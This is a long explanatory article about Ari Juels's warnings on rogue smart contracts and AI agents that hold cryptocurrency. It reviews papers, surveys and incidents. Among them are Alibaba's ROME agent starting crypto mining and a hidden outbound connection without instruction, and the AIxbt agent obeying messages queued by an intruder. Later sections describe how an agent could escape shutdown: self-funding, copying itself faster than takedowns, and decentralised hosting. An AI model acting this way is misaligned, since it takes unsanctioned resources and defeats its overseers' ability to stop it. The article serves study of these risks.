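# Ari Juels's warnings about AI agents on blockchains, and the safeguards he proposes

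## Who Ari Juels is and what he has warned about

Ari Juels is an American computer scientist who studies cryptography and computer security at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. Since 2015 he has warned that criminals could use blockchain programs that nobody can switch off. Since 2024 he has extended the warning to artificial intelligence, arguing that an AI system that controls cryptocurrency may be able to escape human control. He has made the case in research papers, opinion columns, interviews and a thriller. He is also chief scientist at a company that sells some of the technology in question.

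### Blockchains, smart contracts and oracles

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep together and whose past entries no single party can change. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best-known examples. The computers use a shared procedure to agree on which transactions count, so the ledger should keep working when some of them break down or try to block a payment. Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, but some other blockchains have had repeated ones, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that Juels co-edited.

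The money on such a ledger is cryptocurrency. People hold and send it through a wallet, which is essentially an account controlled by a secret cryptographic key. Whoever has the key can spend the money. Opening a wallet requires no bank or identity papers, and nothing in the system checks that the owner is human.

A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain and holds and pays out money by fixed rules. For example, to insure an outdoor concert, the organiser pays a premium into the contract, the insurer deposits the insured sum, and the code pays the organiser if it rains. Neither side has to trust the other, because neither can hold the money back. Much of this assurance comes from immutability, which means that nobody can normally change or remove a recorded transaction or the code of a contract already in place. A programmer can build in a way to stop or replace a contract,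 and Juels worries about programmers who would choose not to.

The concert contract's code can't check the weather itself, so it needs an oracle, a service that brings facts from the outside world to a smart contract. An oracle can guarantee only where a fact came from. If the contract's rules name a certain weather site, the oracle shows that the report of rain came from that site, but the report's accuracy depends on the site.

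An AI agent is software that uses a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can read and write ordinary prose) to plan and take actions towards a goal with little supervision. Some agents already have wallets. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain*, software that makes financial transactions with no human involved has moved from speculation to practice.

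### A security researcher with a stake in oracles

Juels studied Latin literature and mathematics at Amherst College and earned his doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 1996. He then spent years at the security company RSA, where he became chief scientist. According to his online curriculum vitae (Juels, 2024), he joined Cornell Tech in 2014, has co-directed the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a university research consortium, since 2016, and has been chief scientist of Chainlink since 2020.

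Much of Juels's earlier work identified how new technologies could go wrong, before many people had been hurt. The headlines in his *Selected press coverage of my work* include a "thiefproof" car key whose code he and colleagues broke (2005), flaws in no-swipe credit cards (2006) and a method for copying other people's AI models (2016). Security researchers commonly publish attacks so that others will build defences. His writing on criminal contracts belongs to this tradition, and describes what somebody could build rather than what criminals are doing.

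His post at Chainlink is a reason to treat his claims with more caution. The company sells oracle services, and it took over two oracle systems from Cornell, Town Crier in 2018 and DECO in 2020. It also markets its products as protection against misbehaving agents, and its *The Guide to Onchain AI Agent Safety* has a section on the company's own role in keeping agents safe. Juels therefore has a commercial interest in the field he warns about. His diagnosis is awkward for an oracle company, because it makes oracles a necessary part of the dangerous systems, and anyone can check its logic without trusting him. But his remedies often rely on oracles to carry out safety checks, which would be good for Chainlink's business, so his word alone should count for less there.

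### The Ring of Gyges

Juels gave his first warning in a 2015 paper with Ahmed Kosba of the University of Maryland and Elaine Shi of Cornell, which circulated that summer as "The Ring of Gyges: Using Smart Contracts for Crime". Bitcoin Magazine's *The Future of Smart Contracts* explained that the ring comes from Plato's *Republic* and makes its wearer invisible at will. The final version of *The Ring of Gyges* appeared at a leading computer-security conference in Vienna in October 2016, with a new subtitle about "the future of criminal smart contracts".

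In the abstract of a talk on the work at MIT that April, Juels (2016) argued that cryptocurrencies had already helped some criminal businesses by letting people pay under false names and without a middleman. He wrote that smart contracts would widen the range of crimes that could be profitable, from leaking secrets and stealing cryptographic keys to arson, murder and terrorism. He called for policy and technical safeguards because, in his view, smart contracts held "considerable promise" for good uses that crime might spoil.

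In her net.wars review of Juels's later novel, *The Oracle*, the technology journalist Wendy Grossman traces the fear of an anonymous market in crime to Timothy May, a physicist who predicted in 1988 that cryptography would make such markets possible. May's scheme lacked a means of payment, which Bitcoin supplied twenty years later. But when two criminals have never met, the client may still refuse to pay, or the accomplice may take the money and do nothing, and neither can go to court. A smart contract removes the need for trust because it is a program that holds the money and releases it by rule. Allen and colleagues observe that people with the least trustworthy partners stand to gain a good deal from that.

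The 2015 paper called these programs "criminal smart contracts." Juels now mostly calls them "rogue smart contracts," meaning ones that pay for a crime or sell a criminal service.

### The red balloon

The IC3 survey explains the mechanism with a mild example. A contract offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument, and a prankster decides to earn it by flying a giant red balloon from the top. Before it pays, the contract must establish that the vandalism took place and that the person claiming the reward did it.

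The prankster first chooses a distinctive detail of his plan, which the survey calls a calling card. Here it is the phrase "red balloon". He sends the contract a cryptographic commitment to the phrase, which keeps it secret and prevents him from changing it later. Then he flies the balloon, and after the newspapers report it, he reveals the phrase to the contract. The contract uses an oracle to query a language model about whether a red balloon features in recent news about vandalism at the monument. The model returns yes, and the contract pays.

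Once the story is in the papers, anybody can claim to have been behind the balloon, but only someone who knew of the plan could have sealed those words in advance. The timing therefore serves as identification, and no one has to give a name. The survey warns that if the parties also use payment methods that are hard to trace, both the person who offers the reward and the person who collects it may stay anonymous.

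Most of this was already feasible in 2015. Commitments are a standard tool of cryptography, and smart contracts are designed to pay out when a condition is met. For some of the crimes in the paper, a contract could even do the checking alone, since arithmetic can settle whether a string of digits is the right cryptographic key. Checking a news story is harder. A contract can handle a share price or a temperature, but every reporter words an article differently. A simple search for "red balloon" would miss a story about "an enormous scarlet inflatable" and would accept one in which the police deny that there was ever a red balloon. A human referee could tell the difference, but both sides would have to trust that person, whom the police could find. A language model can read the article and act as the referee instead, which is why Juels considers the arrival of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 important.

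A language model makes the red-balloon contract conceivable but not dependable, because such models have weaknesses that Juels himself has described, though he was writing about honest contracts. In *AI Safety for Smart Contracts Is AI Safety for the World*, an opinion piece for the news site CoinDesk, Juels and Moroney (2024) imagine a concert promoter called Alice whose contract uses a language model to decide on refunds. (Laurence Moroney worked on AI at Google at the time.) One day the company behind the model updates it, and the contract starts to refuse refunds that it used to grant. On another, a customer hides an instruction to send $10,000 in a refund request, and the model follows it. Both faults would be at least as serious in a rogue contract. Alice can repair the damage by hand, but the creator of an unstoppable contract cannot, and the people likely to try tricking it are criminals.

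### *The Oracle* and the interviews of 2024

Juels turned the idea into a novel, *The Oracle*, which Talos Press released on 20 February 2024. Its hero is a New York cryptographer who works on blockchains and oracles. An FBI agent who investigates art crime asks for his help with a rogue contract that offers $10,000 for the death of an archaeology professor. A second contract offers $700,000 for a list of seven people, with the hero's name at the top, and he has a few days to work out who wrote the code. The plot also involves a cult devoted to the oracle at Delphi, so the title refers to both kinds of oracle. In *Outsmarting Smart Contracts*, a review for a Hungarian central-bank journal, Kovacs (2024) says the book is meant both to entertain and to raise awareness. Juels told Bloomberg's Olga Kharif that he had not set out to write a cautionary tale, but "when ChatGPT dropped, suddenly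 the landscape changed".

Kharif reported in *New Thriller From Cornell's Ari Juels Imagines Weaponizing Blockchain*, on 15 February 2024, that according to Juels the technology for the exact contract in the book did not exist yet but would arrive in a few years. Two weeks later, in CoinDesk's *What's at the Intersection of Crypto and AI?* (2024), Juels said such contracts were impossible with existing infrastructure but at least plausible with existing technology, meaning that the parts existed but nobody had combined them. He gave a similar estimate of when the contracts would become possible, "at least a few years". He also told CoinDesk that they had not been plausible at all when he began the book, because there was no capable language model.

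That last remark seems inconsistent with the 2016 MIT abstract, which claimed to show that criminal contracts, including those for murder and arson, were feasible "in the near future". Eight years later, the physical crimes were still a few years away. The earlier claim holds up better for contracts involving secrets and keys, which require far less interpretation of the news. For the crimes that attract headlines, Juels identified the design early but expected it to be feasible too soon.

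In the CoinDesk interview, Juels also said that the financial system "can be a vector of AI escape", the remark about AI that people most often connect with him. "If you control money, you can have an impact on the real world," he said. He said that when people imagine AI agents slipping out of control, they picture vehicles, power plants or weapons and forget about money, especially cryptocurrency, which he thinks is particularly well suited to control by software.

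This is a different danger from the red balloon. A rogue contract serves a person who wants a crime committed, and the language model only reads the news and answers yes or no. In an escape, the AI system itself uses money to pursue some aim that its makers did not choose. Juels tends to treat the two as one problem. In *What can blockchain do for AI?*, a column for the crypto news site Blockworks that followed the novel's release, he takes issue with Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, who had written that AI and blockchains "are made for each other". Juels agrees that they fit well together, and that is what worries him. But he then says that his 2015 paper was about this problem, when it was about human criminals. A convincing design for a rogue contract shows that software can verify a crime, but it is not evidence that an AI agent would want to escape,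 or could support itself if it did. Juels addressed agents with money more directly in 2025 in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, written with the researcher Bill Marino.

When CoinDesk asked Juels what people overreact to, he named AI doomsday scenarios, though he said he was no expert on them. He compared them to the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. The chaos never came, and Juels credited hidden "circuit breakers" throughout society, which he expected to work again if an AI agent went rogue. The comparison is weaker than he allowed, because companies and governments had spent years repairing software before that date. Y2K can equally serve as a case for early and expensive work. Moreover, his own warning is about programs built so that no circuit breaker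 can reach them.

His hopes for combining the two technologies have more substance. He and Moroney argued that language models could let contracts follow rules in plain English, such as a refund policy or a legal code, whereas today's contracts need rigid code that few people can read. They also argued that the tools blockchain engineers use to prove where data comes from could help make AI systems more reliable. They expected the result to be "massively and mutually beneficial". In the Blockworks column, Juels also writes of "clear promise", though he spends most of it challenging his own industry's sales talk. He points out that registering a photograph of a flying saucer on a blockchain proves that the picture existed by a certain date, but provides no evidence about aliens. As an oracle company's chief scientist, he has no obvious reason to write that, which counts in favour of his independence.

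On 19 November 2024 the podcast Epicenter released an hour-long conversation with Juels, *Can AI Weaponize Blockchain Smart Contracts?* He had discussed the 2015 paper on the podcast years earlier, in an episode called *Authenticated Data Feeds and Criminal Smart Contracts*, which dealt with what criminals could do with trustworthy data from the web. By 2024 the listed topics had shifted to include the convergence of oracles with language models and ways for oracle systems to block malicious uses.

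### The IC3 survey of 2026

The red balloon comes from a survey that IC3 published in June 2026 and revised on 21 August. Juels edited it with Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon University. Its 25 authors are mostly from universities, with a few from blockchain companies, so it is a broader statement than anything Juels has written alone.

The survey concludes that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". It finds that AI already helps to detect fraud and faulty contracts, and works best in controlled settings with plenty of examples to learn from. Cryptographic tools can make it harder to tamper with AI systems. The evidence for more ambitious claims is weaker. Enthusiasts for training AI models on scattered computers have mostly shown that it can be done, but have yet to compare its cost properly with that of an ordinary data centre. Supporters of cryptocurrency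 as money for AI agents have yet to show that it beats conventional payment systems.

In the University of Bern's announcement, *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO*, Juels described crypto as a "hard" technology with exact rules and AI as a "soft" one that nobody fully understands. He said combining them naively "can be like soldering Jell-O". He added: "Combined well, though, crypto can channel AI's fluid power into secure and reliable systems."

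The survey has a section on rogue contracts under the heading "Future Risk". It describes their design and possible countermeasures, including oracles that refuse harmful requests, but reports no real case. This neither confirms nor refutes Juels's forecast, since the "few years" he mentioned in early 2024 had not quite passed by then. In their summary, Allen and colleagues list rogue contracts alongside unstoppable autonomous agents, AI agents that nobody can shut down. They leave the question of which of these threats are realistic to further research.

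## What changes when an AI agent holds cryptocurrency

In July 2025, Marino and Juels argued in a position paper that giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts could create "categorically new vectors of AI harm", meaning entirely new ways for AI systems to do damage. The paper reports no experiments. The revised 2026 version opens with three real incidents.

Developers may give an AI agent cryptocurrency by connecting it to a wallet so that it can pay for things. An agent might also get cryptocurrency on its own, by learning to use tools that nobody taught it to use. Letting agents handle money is already common. Ang (2026) reports in *Who's trading your crypto?* that more than 150,000 customers of the brokerage Robinhood had opened accounts for AI agents by late September 2026, and that the crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have added similar features.

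The next premise is that agents go wrong. They make errors, people misuse them, and some may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Marino and Juels claim that whatever goes wrong with an agent, a blockchain makes the result harder to contain. They don't try to prove that misalignment is likely, and they acknowledge that some critics think such fears are overblown and that better training may solve much of the problem. Their approach is sensible because concerns about errors and misuse don't require speculation about the aims of future AI systems.

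The argument also assumes that the agent can spend freely, which many agents can't. In *AI agents are handling real money*, Consensys, the company behind the MetaMask wallet, distinguishes agents with unrestricted control of their keys from agents that spend under limits their owners can revoke. It urged the US standards agency NIST to treat the two differently. Consensys sells tools for setting such limits, but the distinction is real. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, most agents now transacting on blockchains have guardrails such as spending caps and lists of approved actions. The argument therefore applies fully only to the rest.

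### Four properties, and what a bank can do

Marino and Juels base their argument on four properties of blockchains. Each rules out a response available to a bank when a customer or their software misbehaves.

| Property | On a blockchain | At a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No company or government runs the ledger, so nobody can easily block a payment or halt a contract. | Staff can freeze the account. |
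| Immutability | Nobody can normally undo a payment or remove a contract. | Staff can often reverse a mistaken or fraudulent payment. |
| Pseudonymity | An account carries a string of characters in place of a name. | The bank knows who its customer is. |
| Trustless transactions | A contract pays out by itself when its conditions hold, so strangers can do business without trusting each other. | The bank can refuse to handle the payment. |

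Sovereignty and immutability are easy to confuse. If an agent starts emptying its owner's savings account, a bank that notices can freeze the account to prevent further payments, then try to recall the earlier ones. On a blockchain, sovereignty makes it harder to freeze the account, and immutability makes it harder to recall the payments. Banks can't recover every transfer either, and Marino and Juels say only that conventional payments can often be reversed.

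Because blockchain accounts are pseudonymous, an observer may be unable to tell whether an account's owner is a person or software. Marino and Juels repeat the old joke that "on the blockchain, no one knows you're a refrigerator".

### Autonomy, Anonymity and Automaticity

Marino and Juels derive three vectors from the four properties and follow one imaginary agent through all of them. The agent's task is to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. It writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, which pays earlier members with money from new ones, and it collects a share.

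**Autonomy** is the difficulty of stopping an agent from doing harm through a blockchain, or of repairing the harm afterwards. It comes from sovereignty and immutability. The name is a little misleading, since autonomy usually means the ability to act without supervision, but here it means that other people can't intervene. In the example, the authorities may learn of the pyramid scheme and still be unable to take the contract down. The agent can keep drawing the proceeds and spend them on something worse, and even if somebody switches it off, the contract may go on taking money from new victims.

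Marino and Juels include harms on the blockchain itself, such as fraud and market manipulation, and harms outside it, such as bribery. They also include activity that looks innocent. An agent might trade cryptocurrency quite legally to raise money for computing power, then use the computers for cyberattacks. Nobody would have had grounds to stop the trading, even if they could. (Marino and Juels also argue that cryptocurrency could help agents to gain dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves onto rented computers.)

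**Anonymity**, which comes from pseudonymity, is the difficulty of connecting harm to the agent behind it. Investigators who find the pyramid scheme may not be able to trace it to its author, so they don't know which agent to shut down. They may also fail to notice a harmful agent because its trades look like everybody else's. If researchers can't tell agents' scams from people's, they can't count them, which makes it hard to judge how much protection is worth paying for.

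Trustless transactions give an agent **automaticity**, the ease with which it can recruit helpers and suppliers because a smart contract guarantees that they will be paid. The imaginary agent now bets its proceeds on a prediction market, where people stake money on future events. It bets that certain politicians will die, then publishes a contract that offers a bounty for killing them. A killer who would never trust an unknown client can still rely on the contract for payment, perhaps without knowing that the client is software. The offer may remain open after the agent is gone.

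The vectors need different remedies. A working off switch would address much of Autonomy, but it would do little against an agent that nobody could identify, which is the problem of Anonymity. Automaticity concerns the people an agent can pay to do what it can't do itself. The vectors also depend on one another. A killer has no reason to trust a bounty that the client can withdraw, so Automaticity requires a contract that is hard to change, and anything that makes the contract easier to change also makes recruitment harder.

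The example becomes less convincing as it goes on. Pyramid schemes already exist on blockchains, and Juels helped to analyse one called Forsage, which people ran through a contract on Ethereum. But a pyramid scheme needs a steady supply of recruits, and a contract doesn't advertise. A scheme whose author has disappeared would probably attract fewer victims over time unless its members kept promoting it. The assassination bounty depends on a rogue contract that can verify a killing, and nobody has shown that a contract can do this dependably. Marino and Juels mention a more ordinary form of Automaticity that seems much more likely, in which an honest company rents computers to anyone who pays and never learns that the customer is an AI agent.

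### What happened in the three incidents

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 and the goal of turning it into $1 million. Strangers then created a memecoin, a token that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble, named it after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that a user of the social network X claimed his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and asked the agent for 4 SOL (a little over $300 in the Solana blockchain's currency). The agent sent him all of its memecoins, more than 50 million tokens.

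Early reports differ on the value. SolanaFloor and *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, both put it at about $441,000. The headline of Godbole (2026), *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, rounds this up, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gives roughly $250,000. These are all paper values for a token whose price was moving fast. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for some $40,000, which better indicates what the tokens were worth to anyone who needed cash.

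The OECD entry attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Pash says, according to SolanaFloor, that the agent's software had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and that after the restart the agent had no record of the tokens it already owned. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them. Immutability made this ordinary error permanent, but the error involved no misalignment, and a cap on payment size would have prevented it. The error may not have been costly either. The token's price jumped 32%, and some people on X suspected a publicity stunt, Godbole reports. By the end of the weekend, according to SolanaFloor, trading fees and new interest had lifted the agent's wallet above $300,000.

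The incident at the Chinese technology company Alibaba is more interesting for the larger claim, because nobody had given the agent any cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes training an agent called ROME on programming tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. Early one morning, the company's firewall flagged the training servers for probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn new coins. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, and comparing their timing with the agent's logs showed that the agent had started the relevant programs itself, without being instructed to and without needing to for any task.

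Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presented this as an escape. Wang and colleagues report that the agent opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could have let someone get around the firewall. But they describe the connection and the mining separately, and don't say that either was used for the other. They also don't mention a wallet or a sum of money, so there is no evidence that the agent ever owned any cryptocurrency.

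Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the case to a long-standing warning that powerful AI systems will pursue certain instrumental goals whatever their main task. An instrumental goal is one that helps achieve other goals, as making money often does. Wang and colleagues also call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, but they don't identify any way mined coins would have helped ROME finish its programming tasks. The incident is solid evidence that an agent can start mining without instructions, but much weaker evidence that the agent was trying to make money.

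The theft from AIxbt, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, is the most conventional of the three, because a human thief took the money by breaking into an account. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, someone reportedly got into the agent's control panel on 18 March 2025 and queued two messages telling it to send money. It transferred 55.5 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $106,200. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) roughly agrees, giving figures of 55 ether and $100,000. The theft was easy because the agent followed the messages, and hard to reverse because the transfer was on a blockchain, but an intruder controlling a simple payment program could have done much the same.

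People were still in charge in all three cases. Pash restarted his agent, Alibaba's engineers traced the behaviour and began training against it, and AIxbt's operators changed its keys. The incidents show that agents with access to money or computers can make expensive mistakes, follow a thief's orders and do things nobody asked for, but none shows an agent that people were unable to stop.

### How complete are the four properties?

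Marino and Juels concede that blockchains are less sovereign, immutable and pseudonymous than their admirers say. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money often check their customers' identities. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze funds. Most ledgers are public, so anyone can follow a payment from account to account, which is how reporters learned within days what the recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens had done with them. In 2016, after a thief drained an investment fund called The DAO, most of Ethereum's users overrode the blockchain's immutability by adopting new software that returned the money.

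They reply that these gaps make the harms milder without removing them, and that safeguards can exploit the gaps. They point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. This is a fair reply, but it is also a large concession, because the gaps are widest where agents are most active. Cambridge Judge Business School finds that agents mainly use stablecoins, particularly USDC, because they need predictable prices. USDC's issuer can freeze it. The company that runs an exchange can also turn away an agent that wants to trade there. Ang reports, citing the research lab Transluce, that AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September 2026, and that all the trades failed.

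An agent trying to avoid control could choose a currency that no issuer can freeze, such as Bitcoin. Cambridge Judge Business School describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models 9,000 scenarios about money without suggesting any currency. The models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases and Bitcoin for long-term savings in 79%. The institute is devoted to Bitcoin and so has an interest in that result, and stating a preference in a test is very different from planning to act on it. Still, the result suggests that agents now use currencies that can be frozen out of convenience. A rescue like Ethereum's is also unlikely to help, because it required most of the network to agree, and nobody would seek that agreement over a pyramid scheme of ordinary size.

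### Are the harms really new?

People ran scams and made irreversible mistakes on blockchains long before agents had wallets. Blockworks' *Ross Ulbricht donation wallet enjoys perfect PvE moment* describes a mistake very similar to Lobstar Wilde's, but not made by an AI agent. Someone sent a memecoin worth $15 million on paper to a wallet that collected donations for Ulbricht, the founder of the Silk Road drug market. Whoever controlled the wallet tried to sell $12 million of it and set the wrong price. A trading bot bought the tokens and resold them for $600,000, and the wallet received nothing.

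Marino and Juels argue that the new kinds of harm arise only when AI agents are combined with blockchains. Agents bring properties of their own to this combination. They can operate in great numbers, they make mistakes or turn out misaligned, they pursue intermediate goals such as acquiring money, and they can develop dangerous abilities. Marino and Juels cite these properties in reply to an objection they anticipate, that agents are merely new perpetrators of old harms.

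There is good evidence for the part about scale. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier quotes an experiment that tested AI agents on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, to rule out attacks the models might have read about. On those contracts, three models developed attacks worth a combined $4.6 million, and those models are now about a year old. But an agent that robs contracts faster than a human hacker is still committing the same crime. The other items on the list are less distinctive than they look, since people also make mistakes and want money.

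"Categorically new" is therefore an overstatement. Marino and Juels justify the phrase by saying that the harms are so hard to prevent or reverse, and so easy to multiply, that they differ in kind from earlier AI harms, but those are differences of degree. The comparison has some merit, because a biased hiring program stops rejecting people when the employer switches it off, while a pyramid scheme on a blockchain may outlast the agent that wrote it. But a scheme written by a human may equally outlast its author.

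A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. The law deals with fraud largely by finding the person responsible, and the prospect of prison deters some people. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. That approach fails if an anonymous developer releases an agent onto computers that no single party controls, and the agent goes on earning, adapting and hiring help without an owner. Fraud by such an agent would be new because nobody could arrest or deter the active perpetrator.

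## Could such an agent escape human control?

An agent that keeps earning and hiring help without an owner would have to survive attempts to stop it. Allen and colleagues define an unstoppable autonomous agent (UAA) as an autonomous agent that nobody can shut down. A UAA may also have a wallet, social media accounts and access to other software, but the definition doesn't require them.

A UAA could come about in two ways. Somebody could deploy an agent specifically to persist, perhaps with malicious intent, which would require only capable software and a person willing to release it. Or an agent doing an ordinary job could act against its operator's wishes by breaking out of its sandbox (the closed environment that contains it) and copying itself elsewhere.

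### Two kinds of autonomy

In a chapter on misconceptions, Allen and colleagues reject the claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it "survive" on its own. Juels co-edited the chapter a year after he and Marino warned about agents with wallets, so he might seem to have changed his mind.

The chapter separates two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers usually mean that a system acts on what it perceives and learns, not only on preset rules, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. Blockchain engineers mean that a program keeps running despite attempts to tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. The concert-insurance contract has a lot of execution autonomy and no intelligence autonomy. A trading agent on a rented server is the opposite. It can devise a strategy nobody taught it, but an administrator can turn off the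 server halfway through a trade.

A wallet lets an agent pay for things without a person approving each payment, but it doesn't make the model smarter or the server harder to turn off. Conventional payment systems can offer the same automation, though the survey acknowledges that blockchain payments are harder to block and treat software and people alike.

Marino and Juels, however, argue that mere access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts should count as a dangerous capability. Safety researchers use this term for abilities that suggest an AI system could do great harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or developing weapons, and testing for them is a central part of evaluating new models. Researchers commonly include the ability to acquire resources. Marino and Juels call acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from that ability, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange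 for goods and services. An agent could use it to pay for copies of itself or to buy stolen passwords for a cyberattack. Some tests of self-replication already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

The two positions are largely compatible. Marino and Juels mostly describe cryptocurrency as a stepping stone, and they often consider a payment or a contract hard to stop, rather than the agent itself. A pyramid scheme on Ethereum has execution autonomy even if the agent that wrote it runs on somebody's laptop. But "virtually indistinguishable" goes too far, because an agent can't buy anything without money in its wallet, and even with money it still needs somewhere to run.

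### What an agent needs besides money

To become unstoppable, an agent would need computing that no single party can switch off, a way to obtain it, and the ability to keep running on it as conditions change. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent might get there in stages. Today's agents depend on a sponsor who pays for their computing. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs (E[R] ≥ C), including the model, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Whoever runs its server can still shut it down, however much money it has.

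Earning enough is difficult in itself. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting a graphics processor that can run a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The blogging agent might therefore have just covered its rent or fallen well short. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs. Newer agents would probably do better, but Qu and colleagues know of no thorough test that measures both agents' earnings and their spending, so it is hard to tell how close they are to breaking even.

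An agent could reduce its dependence on one server by renting others and copying itself to them. Qu and colleagues argue that it can persist if it creates working copies faster than other people shut them down. If hosting companies close two of its servers a day and it opens three, the number of copies grows, even though no single copy lasts long. This reasoning works best if the copies disappear one at a time, because a cloud company that learned to recognise the agent could close all its accounts there in an afternoon. In the last stage that Qu and colleagues describe, the agent can therefore revise its own code and methods in response.

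It is less clear where such an agent could run. A smart contract is hard to stop because many independent computers run it, but a language model needs far more computing power than a contract. Allen and colleagues consider today's blockchains poorly suited to the storage and computing demands of AI development. An agent could instead run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that protects a program from the machine's owner. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between ElizaOS, a maker of agent software, and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers run agents this way. This can stop the owner from reading the agent's secret key or altering its code, but not from unplugging the machine.

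The agent would therefore need many machines with different owners. People can already rent out their own graphics processors through some networks, and according to the survey, small jobs such as running a finished model should cost less there than at a large cloud company. Nobody owns all the machines, so each owner can switch off only their own. But many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only", according to the same survey, so a company may still be able to remove the agent.

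Software can rent the machines it runs on. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of programs that deliver files and rent their own servers with bitcoin. A person starts the first program, and later ones follow economic settings inherited from it. The researchers ran the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market, in preparation for a live launch. The experiment supports the idea that software can handle the buying, but a replica can't show how real hosting companies would respond.

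A wallet may help an agent most with identity checks. In the tests that the survey cites, models had particular trouble proving who they were, which cloud companies often require. Qu and colleagues note that some AI and cloud services accept cryptocurrency, and argue that agents would depend on such services because they have no legal identity with which to open a bank account. If a service accepts cryptocurrency without checking identity, a wallet removes a major obstacle and could help an agent buy execution autonomy, which the wallet doesn't provide by itself.

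### What the tests have found

The survey cites two kinds of evidence that agents are becoming more capable of this. One is the length of the tasks they can complete alone, measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. According to the evaluation group METR, this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. Air and colleagues cite a newer METR estimate of roughly four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the earlier rate.

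Task length matters because an agent that has to pay for its own computing must keep track of its plans for weeks, and small early mistakes can accumulate until the work fails. But unlike a test task, staying in business has no clear end, so even very long tasks may be a poor guide to how long an agent would last unsupervised.

The other evidence concerns self-replication. Allen and colleagues report that existing models can make a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine, but that copying themselves onto outside machines "remains out of reach". The second claim was already out of date when IC3 revised the survey in August 2026. In May, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had reported that models in a test broke into other computers and installed working copies of themselves, some of which then did the same.

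The success rate rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The Claude models copied a different, freely downloadable model because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The test conditions were easy. The researchers told the models to replicate, directed them to deliberately weak targets and left out the defences a real company would have. The target machines also needed powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the open internet have.

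The newest result comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Reuters reported in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, and that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, struggled.

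Anthropic's researchers think small models may be only months away from copying themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices. In one experiment, they ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the experiments were simplified and didn't show self-replication, because the model in control ran elsewhere. The objection about control is important because if the copies depend on a model on a company's server, the company can stop them by turning that server off.

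In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Self-spreading malware is an old problem, and Air and colleagues call it routine. They argue that AI would make it more adaptable, since a model could look for weaknesses in unfamiliar systems.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the separate skills that self-replication requires. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, Transformer reports in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But AISI thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain computing power and keep access to it. It also had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate.

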